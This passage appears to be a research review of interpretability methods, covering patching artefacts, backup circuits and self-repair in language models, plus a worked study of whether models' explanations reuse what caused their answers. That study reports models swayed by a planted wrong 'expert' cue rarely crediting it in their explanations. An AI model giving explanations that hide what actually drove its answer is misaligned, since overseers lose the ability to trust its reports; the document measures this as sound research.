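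They give a small example of a harmful shift. A network takes a state $(a,b,c,d)$, computes three hidden units, and assigns the label A if their sum is positive:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ b - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ a + b - c - d)$$

The patch adds the average difference between states of class A and states of class B, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| State | $(a,b,c,d)$ | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Sum |
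|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The first patched state switches to the label A only through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. The patch still seems to succeed, because both patched states get the label A.

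Grant and colleagues confirm this by moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, which removes the switch. This check is less decisive than it seems, because an average of natural states can itself be unnatural. Here the nearest mixture, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, is the average of the two natural A states, and the network does not label it A either.

A patch may also have side effects that appear only in another context. In an extended version of the network, $u_3$ and a context signal both contribute to a third label, C. A context signal of 0.8 is too weak to produce C in any natural run, but it produces C after the first B state is patched. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing patches in several contexts and reporting how far they move the activations from their natural range.

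They also tested a way to reduce these shifts, the counterfactual latent loss, which is a penalty that researchers can add when training DAS. It pulls the patched state towards the average of natural states with the feature values that the patch is meant to produce. In a synthetic task with ten classes, the distance between patched and natural states was 0.032 for an alignment trained with the usual objective and 0.007 for one trained with only the penalty, while the success rate stayed above 99%. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering the success rate.

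In the synthetic task, smaller shifts also correlated with better transfer to new classes, and shift size explained 73% of the variance in success. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful shifts. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller shift can still activate an unused pathway.

### Which tests expose an unused route

Random directions are a poor control for this error, even when they match the real direction's length or the activations' covariance. They rarely combine an ignored coordinate with a dormant one in the right proportions, so a direction found by optimisation easily outperforms them. Checking the length of the patched activation can also miss the error, as in the two-dimensional example, where the two natural states and the patched state all have length 1.

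Several other experiments are more informative:

- Patch the whole component. An effect from one direction but not from the whole activation suggests a dormant pathway. It isn't proof, because another part of the activation may cancel a real effect.
- Remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, rescale the rest, and patch again. A large fall in the effect is a warning.
- Record what the component sends to later layers in normal runs. A signal that does not vary with the feature there cannot mediate the feature's effect.
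- Repeat the search after giving the component random weights. If it works equally well, the effect does not depend on what the component learned.
- Search in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because the signal cannot bypass it at the patched position. Unnatural states remain possible there.

### When removing a real cause changes nothing

The opposite error is to miss a component that carries the effect because corrupting it leaves the output unchanged. Philosophers have long discussed such cases. Suppose a general and a major both order a soldier to advance, and the soldier obeys whoever has the higher rank. The general's order causes the advance, but without it the soldier would have advanced on the major's order. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) models this case with three artificial neurons. Switching off the general's neuron does not change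 the soldier's, so a test that only compares the soldier's neuron with and without the general's misses the cause.

This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. In overdetermination, several causes are active together and each is enough, as when two officers of equal rank give the same order at once. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) shows that the two are hard to distinguish even in formal theories. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods have the same problem because they also test whether the output would change without a given component.

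When either of two network components, $M$ and $B$, can produce the output alone, a researcher can often distinguish overdetermination from preemption by experiment. In overdetermination, both components are active in the clean run, while in preemption $B$ becomes active only when $M$ fails.

| Experiment | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt $M$ in the clean run | Output unchanged | Output unchanged |
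| Corrupt $M$ and record $B$ | $B$ stays active | $B$ becomes active |
| Corrupt $M$ and hold $B$ at its normal value | Output unchanged | Output lost |
| Corrupt both | Output lost | Output lost |
| Write the clean $M$ into the corrupted run | Output restored | Output restored |

A null of random components cannot reveal either case, because corrupting random components also leaves the output unchanged. $M$ therefore looks like the null however many random components the researcher draws. The negative interaction between $M$ and the rest of the network is a useful warning, but it does not identify the backup.

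Mueller describes a related way to miss a cause. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, an early component can be essential to a later one without affecting the final output.

One remedy is to measure effects on the later component's activation instead of on the model's output. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item, but no earlier features that explained how that feature arose. Mueller measured effects on the layer 3 feature and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Mueller also found less useful features, such as one for numbers in citations,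 so this approach can make a circuit much larger.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small were the first well-known example of compensation in a language model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's importance to the most likely next token in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the token's logit. The ablation effect is how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recomputed the later layers.

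For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the ablation effect, even though ablation can also damage later computations. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 2 logits might therefore show an ablation effect of only about 0.6 logits.

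The compensation was also predictable at some layers, such as layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLPs. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only explanation.

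Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as a head's direct effect on the logit minus the drop in the logit when the head is ablated. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 logits directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

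Part of this repair needs no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

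Suppose the logit is 15, the head's lost direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change in scale adds 0.30 (0.02 × 15) and the lost direct effect subtracts 0.51 (1.02 × 0.5). The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half the head's effect.

Replacing the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output from other text lowered the divisor on 91% of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, and replacing it with zero lowered the divisor on all of them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as only a rough guide, partly because they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%.

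Another part comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most active one offset at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

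Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components may each reduce whatever error remains in the prediction, so a later one does what an earlier one has not done. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. But previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired, so the idea does not apply to every component.

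### Newer evidence from 2026

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that some backups change role as well as strength. In the intact model, backup head 11.2 hurts performance on the IOI task. Corrupting it improves the logit difference by 0.36, so a test of this head alone would classify it as harmful. Once the name movers are corrupted, the same head helps, and corrupting it lowers the logit difference by 0.24.

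*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring layers also oppose each other in normal runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other.

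The pattern was absent early in OLMo 7B's training and had begun to appear by 21% of the way through, so the architecture alone does not produce it. In the study's interventions, the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. Corrupting a layer would therefore usually weaken the correction that follows, making the layer's measured effect smaller than its direct effect. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern. Many patching methods were developed on GPT-2, so results from that model may understate how often neighbouring layers cancel each other in newer models.

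### Which tests expose a hidden mediator

A gap between the direct effect and the ablation effect shows that later components responded to the ablation, but not how they responded. To find a backup, a researcher can record later components before and after the ablation, then corrupt the suspected backup together with the original component. Holding later components at their normal values also reveals preemption. In *Slaying the Hydra*, this raised the measured effect of the name movers.

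If a head adds 1 logit and a neuron responds by removing 0.7, the head's net contribution in a normal run is 0.3. Ordinary ablation measures this correctly, while ablating the head with the neuron held fixed gives 1, which overstates it. But if a backup takes over when the head is ablated, ordinary ablation understates what the head contributed. A researcher needs to know which response occurred before deciding which figure to report.

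To limit the effect of rescaling, Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the final normalisation fixed and not replacing activations with zero. Holding later components fixed is also risky, because it combines their normal outputs with an earlier output that would normally have changed them. Natural inputs may never produce that combination, so the experiment that reveals a backup can also create an effect through an unused route.

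## A worked case: does a model's explanation reuse what caused its answer?

When a language model is asked to explain an answer it has given, it writes the explanation in new forward passes. In those passes, it could draw on whatever produced the answer, or it could build a plausible justification from the answer alone. People often treat the explanation as a report of the real reasons in either case. Eftekharizadeh tried to distinguish the two possibilities with three kinds of test, each of which produced an impressive number and had its own control.

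Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) had already applied patching to this question in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. They measured how much each token position and layer mattered for the answer and for the explanation, then scored how similar the two patterns were. On commonsense questions, the chat version of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 39 out of 100, and the base version scored 18. But similar patterns are weak evidence of reuse, because some states matter for almost anything a model writes. Eftekharizadeh instead planted a known cause of the answer and tested whether the explanation depended on it.

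### A cause known in advance

The 2,116 questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The difference between a model's answers with and without this cue measures how strongly the cue drives the answer.

| Model | Rise in choosing the named option | Explanations that mention the cue |
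|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

Eftekharizadeh counted mentions with a pattern search and checked them by hand. The search missed only eight mentions across all 8,464 explanations, seven of them because the text stopped just before naming the expert. The study cut every explanation off at 48 tokens, so the rates don't measure what a longer explanation would have mentioned.

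Larger models can fail just as often to mention what changed their answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models to explain answers that a planted hint had changed. Qwen3.5-397B credited the hint in 38% of cases when it pointed to an option in a multiple-choice question, and in none when it was the user's own opinion. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 9% and 1%.

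Reading an explanation is not enough to determine whether it reuses what caused the answer, because an explanation can depend on a cue without mentioning it, for example if the cue affects its wording.

### The paired prompts and the outcome

The explanation prompt contained the question with its cue, a line giving X as the answer, and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The paired prompt was identical except that the cue named X′, a different wrong option. Both prompts gave X as the answer, so a patch could change only the explanation.

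The main outcome uses the probabilities of the explanation's first token. Let $p_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the original cue, $p'_t$ its probability under the other cue, and $p^*_t$ its probability after the intervention. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t (p^*_t - p_t)\,u_t}{\sum_t (p'_t - p_t)\,u_t}, \qquad u_t = \ln p'_t - \ln p_t$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and changing the cue moves their probabilities from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%. An intervention that moves them to 55% and 45% scores 0.25 because it moves them a quarter of the way. This score is a mediated fraction, with the effect of changing the cue as the total effect. The denominator is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the distributions before and after the cue changes, so it is zero only if changing the cue has no effect on the probabilities.

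The total effect was small, with a KL divergence of 0.074 between the two versions in the first test. But the cue did change the probabilities, so the explanation depends on it by some route. This does not show whether that route runs through the internal state left from computing the answer.

The study's designated primary outcome was the generated text, but the interventions hardly ever changed a word of it. For Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements of this outcome were exactly zero in the first of three runs. The model always picked the most likely token, so small shifts in probability left the text unchanged. All the conclusions therefore rest on $\Delta$.

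Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing. Designs could change during development. Eftekharizadeh then fixed the rules and ran one test analysis per model, on a sample of 200 to 500 test questions with three random seeds for the nulls. Only the last of the three methods reached the test stage, because the first two failed their controls during development.

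### Concentration in a few components

The first method looks for a small set of components that carries most of the cue's effect. In earlier work on Qwen3-1.7B with a different cue, 24 of 476 components had recovered 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind from the same layers. For the explanation, the top 24 recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones, so the effect looks nearly as concentrated.

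The control, a power gate, checked whether the measurement was precise enough to interpret. On a separate set of questions, the effect had to be at least twice its standard deviation, and the top components had to recover at least twice as much as random ones. The ratios were 0.57 and 1.85, so the measurement met neither condition.

The earlier result for the answer also did not hold when the outcome measure changed. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole sequence instead of one position, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

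The experiment failed its power gate, so it doesn't show whether the explanation uses a few components or many. Passing would not have settled this either, because the random components matched the chosen ones only in layer and kind, not in general importance as the paper's own standard requires.

### Moving states from the answer to the explanation

The second method transplants activations from the answer pass into the explanation pass. On 40 development questions in Qwen3-1.7B, this moved the outcome by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. A researcher who stopped at this result could have reported that the explanation uses the internal state that produced the answer.

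But a donor whose cue named the other option moved the outcome by 0.189. If $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_{X'}$ are the effects of the two donors, the generic part $G$ and the cue-specific part $C$ are

$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}$$

This gives $G = 0.1915$ and $C = -0.0025$, so nearly all the movement was the same whichever option the donor's cue named. An alignment error caused this. One of the prompts was shorter because it left out the cue, so copying by position number put states from the cue's words onto words of the question.

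Eftekharizadeh repeated the test with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the missing cue. Another version used a cue that named a nonexistent option.

| Version | Generic part $G$ | Cue-specific part $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 0.1915 | −0.0025 |
| Neutral sentence | −0.0051 (−0.050 to 0.035) | −0.0009 (−0.020 to 0.011) |
| Nonexistent option | −0.0534 (−0.102 to −0.013) | 0.0012 (−0.026 to 0.022) |

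With the positions aligned, the apparent transfer disappeared. The paper's main text describes the remaining generic effect as clearly nonzero, but the interval for the neutral sentence includes zero. Only the nonexistent option produced a clear generic effect.

Given the interval for $C$, any cue-specific part in the direction that transfer would predict is unlikely to exceed about 1% of the effect of changing the cue. This limit applies to one group of components in one small model, on 40 questions.

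### A direction that encodes the cue

The third method fits directions in the residual stream that represent which option the cue names. A first attempt used a single direction for all questions and failed on held-out data, because one axis can't represent a choice among up to seven options. The revised version treats the state for question $i$ under cue $c$ as a sum:

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

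The term $\alpha_i$ depends on the question, $\beta_c$ depends on the option named, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is the remainder. Subtracting the states for two cues on the same question cancels $\alpha_i$ and leaves the difference between two option vectors, plus a difference in remainders. Least squares estimates the option vectors from many questions. The direction for a given question is $\hat\beta_{X'} - \hat\beta_X$, fitted without that question and scaled to length 1.

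The site was the last token of the question prompt, just before the model answers. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer at which the option vectors best predicted the differences between states on development questions. This was layer 3 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 2 in the other models. On test questions, the predictions explained 94% to 97% of the squared size of these differences ($R^2$). The cue was thus almost perfectly decodable, as one might expect so soon after the model has read it.

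There were two interventions: erasing the part of the state along the direction, and replacing that part with its value under the other cue.

Each intervention was also run along two null directions. One was a random direction drawn with the covariance of real activations, and the other came from the same fitting procedure with scrambled option labels. Two nulls, two interventions and three seeds gave 12 comparisons per model.

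### The two gates

Let $\theta$ be the average effect of the fitted direction and $\theta_0$ that of a null. Gate A limits how much of the effect the null may reproduce:

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}, \qquad \text{upper 95\% limit of } R < 0.50$$

Gate B requires the null's own effect to be small on an outside scale:

$$\text{95\% interval of } \theta_0 \text{ within } [-0.10,\ 0.10]$$

A result counted as evidence that the explanation uses the cue only if it passed both gates and the interval for $\theta$ excluded zero. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of changing the cue.

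| Model | Erasing | Replacing | Passed gate A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02% (−0.07 to 0.03) | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001% (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012% (0.001 to 0.022) | 2 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00% (−0.03 to 0.03) | 1 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047% (0.020 to 0.075) | 6 of 12 |

Qwen3-1.7B had no detectable effect for a null to reproduce. $R$ for erasing ranged from 23 to 124, but only because its denominator was almost zero. Qwen3-8B had a detectable effect of about 0.01%.

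In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the fitted direction had the largest effect in the study, 0.28%, and beat the covariance-matched null in all three seeds. But the scrambled-label directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, above the limit of 50%. The effect therefore can't be treated as specific to the cue, although it would have looked specific with the covariance-matched null alone.

Every comparison passed Gate B, so the gate didn't affect the results. Its limit of 0.10 is about 36 times the largest effect of any fitted direction. The limit applies to the null's effect, not the target's, so the gate can't reject a target effect for being negligible.

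A different flaw in Gate A is that it ignores the sign of the null's effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the covariance-matched null moved the outcome the opposite way, yet the fitted direction still failed against it in two of three seeds. In the third seed, erasing the fitted direction met every written condition against that null. The paper still records a failure for this model, so its verdicts rely on an unwritten requirement that a direction pass against both nulls.

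### How large the edits really were

Directions of equal length can still produce edits of different sizes, so Eftekharizadeh measured the size of each realised edit and divided the null edit's size by that of the fitted direction's edit. The table gives the range of the median ratio across seeds.

| Model | Erasing, scrambled labels | Erasing, covariance-matched | Replacing, scrambled labels | Replacing, covariance-matched |
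|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79–1.10 | 0.79–1.10 | Well below 0.5 | Well below 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5–1.7 | 3.3–3.5 | Well below 0.5 | Well below 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83–1.04 | About 1.9 | Well below 0.5 | Well below 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88–1.23 | 0.83–0.97 | 0.355–0.385 | 0.077–0.087 |

The audit supports the main comparison in Llama-3.2-3B, where the scrambled-label edits were about as large as the real ones. In Qwen3-8B, the null edits were larger than the real ones, which may explain why their effects were also larger.

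In every model, replacement makes a larger edit along the fitted direction than along any other direction of the same length. This is because a replacement moves the state by the amount the two cues' states differ along the chosen direction, and the fitted direction points almost exactly along the full difference between those states.

### The one pass

Eftekharizadeh added Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models, under the same rules. On the selection questions, erasing had an effect of 0.18% (interval 0.03% to 0.35%), and neither null control had a clear effect. This would have been the study's positive finding if it had ended there, but on the test questions the estimate was −0.06% and its interval included zero.

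Replacing did pass in all three seeds against both nulls. But the edit along the fitted direction was about three times as large as the edit for the scrambled-label null and twelve times as large as the edit for the covariance-matched null. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass but treats the difference in edit size as a serious alternative explanation for it.

A rough calculation shows that the evidence for specificity depends on how effects grow with the size of the edit. The scrambled-label null's edit was 36% to 39% as large as the real one and produced 16% to 23% of the real effect. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, the fitted direction still did about twice as much per unit of edit. If they grow with its square, the null should have produced only 13% to 15% of the real effect, which is less than it did, and the apparent specificity disappears. The study did not vary the size of the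 edits, so we can't tell which is right.

### Was the scrambled null too strict?

The scrambled-label null may still contain much of the variable it is supposed to lack. Seven options differ from one another in at most six dimensions, and the $R^2$ values imply that nearly all of the difference between paired states lies in that small space. Fitting scrambled labels to the same differences therefore gives a direction that mixes the wrong options but lies in roughly the same space.

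We can estimate this overlap from the edit sizes for replacing. In Llama-3.2-1B, the median ratio of about 0.37 means that a typical scrambled-label direction has an absolute cosine of roughly 0.35 with the real difference between the two cues' states. That may be enough to matter, because when Luo and colleagues grouped their steering directions by similarity to the real one, those with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of its effect on average.

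Some of the 61% to 76% in Llama-3.2-3B could therefore come from information about the cue that survived the scrambling. If so, erasing does disturb information about which option the cue named, but not only information about the pair being compared.

Other studies have easily passed scrambled-label controls. Raj, for example, found an average gain of 0.124 from real steering directions and almost none from shuffled-label ones. But Raj added the directions to the activations, and shuffled-label directions point backwards about as often as forwards, so their effects cancel in the average even if each one closely resembles the real direction apart from its sign. Eftekharizadeh's test erases directions instead, and erasing a direction is the same operation as erasing its opposite, so the effects don't cancel.

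The result also depends on the threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction beat the scrambled-label null by 0.11%, 0.07% and 0.11% of the effect of changing the cue, and the interval excluded zero in two of the three seeds. Those two would have passed under a rule that required only a detectable excess over the null. Eftekharizadeh fixed the 50% limit before the test, which guards against choosing a convenient one afterwards, but a different limit would have been just as defensible.

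### What the tests could have missed

The most serious weakness is that the experiment edits only one position, in layer 2 or 3. The explanation prompt still contains the cue, and later layers can attend to its words directly, so the edit could have almost no effect even if the explanation relied heavily on the cue. The small effects are therefore weak evidence that explanations don't use the cue.

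The paired prompts also differ in more than which option the cue names. The original cue agrees with the answer under discussion, while the other cue contradicts it. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that an effect could reflect this difference in agreement rather than the option named.

Some explanations were for an answer the model had not chosen, because the prompt always gave X as the answer, even when the model had not followed the cue. In Llama-3.2-1B, the only model that passed, this happened on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions.

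All four models are small, and the cue is an artificial sentence in the prompt. A bias acquired in training might leave a very different trace. Eftekharizadeh claims only that the tests did not establish that explanations use the cue, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

### A stronger design

We can separate the influence of the option the cue names from the influence of its agreement with the answer by combining each of the two cues with each of the two answers, which gives four prompts. Changing the cue from X to X′ removes the agreement when the answer is X and creates it when the answer is X′. Averaging the effect of this change over both answers therefore cancels the influence of agreement, as long as the two influences add.

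To address the choice of site, a researcher could also patch the positions of the cue's own words with states from the other cue. Doing this while holding the answer position fixed would measure how much of the effect comes from attending back to the cue. Editing the answer position while blocking attention to the cue would measure how much still comes through the state at the answer position.

The null edits should match the real edit in size, or in how much they disturb unrelated text, and there should be hundreds of draws instead of three. Each null direction should be reported with its cosine to the real direction. The decision rule should set a minimum for the target effect and a maximum for the null effect, and should state which nulls a direction's effect must exceed.

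A negative conclusion also needs a positive control. Luo and colleagues recommend inserting directions of known similarity to the target and finding the weakest similarity that the test detects.

A more realistic check would use a model whose explanations demonstrably depend on the cue. Karvonen and colleagues came close to producing one by training models on explanations of the models' own behaviour, which the researchers had verified by editing prompts. On multiple-choice questions, the trained Qwen3.5-397B's explanations credited the hint in 70% of cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 29% where it had not. The trained Qwen3-8B's explanations credited it about equally often in both (59% and 58%), so this check would probably need a larger model than any in Eftekharizadeh's study.

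Even then, the trained model might infer the hint's influence by rereading the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues studied a related task, predicting how editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour, and found that a different model trained on the same data did as well as the model itself. A model trained this way could show that a patching test detects use of the cue, but only the experiments that separate the two routes could show that the explanation reuses the computation that produced the answer.
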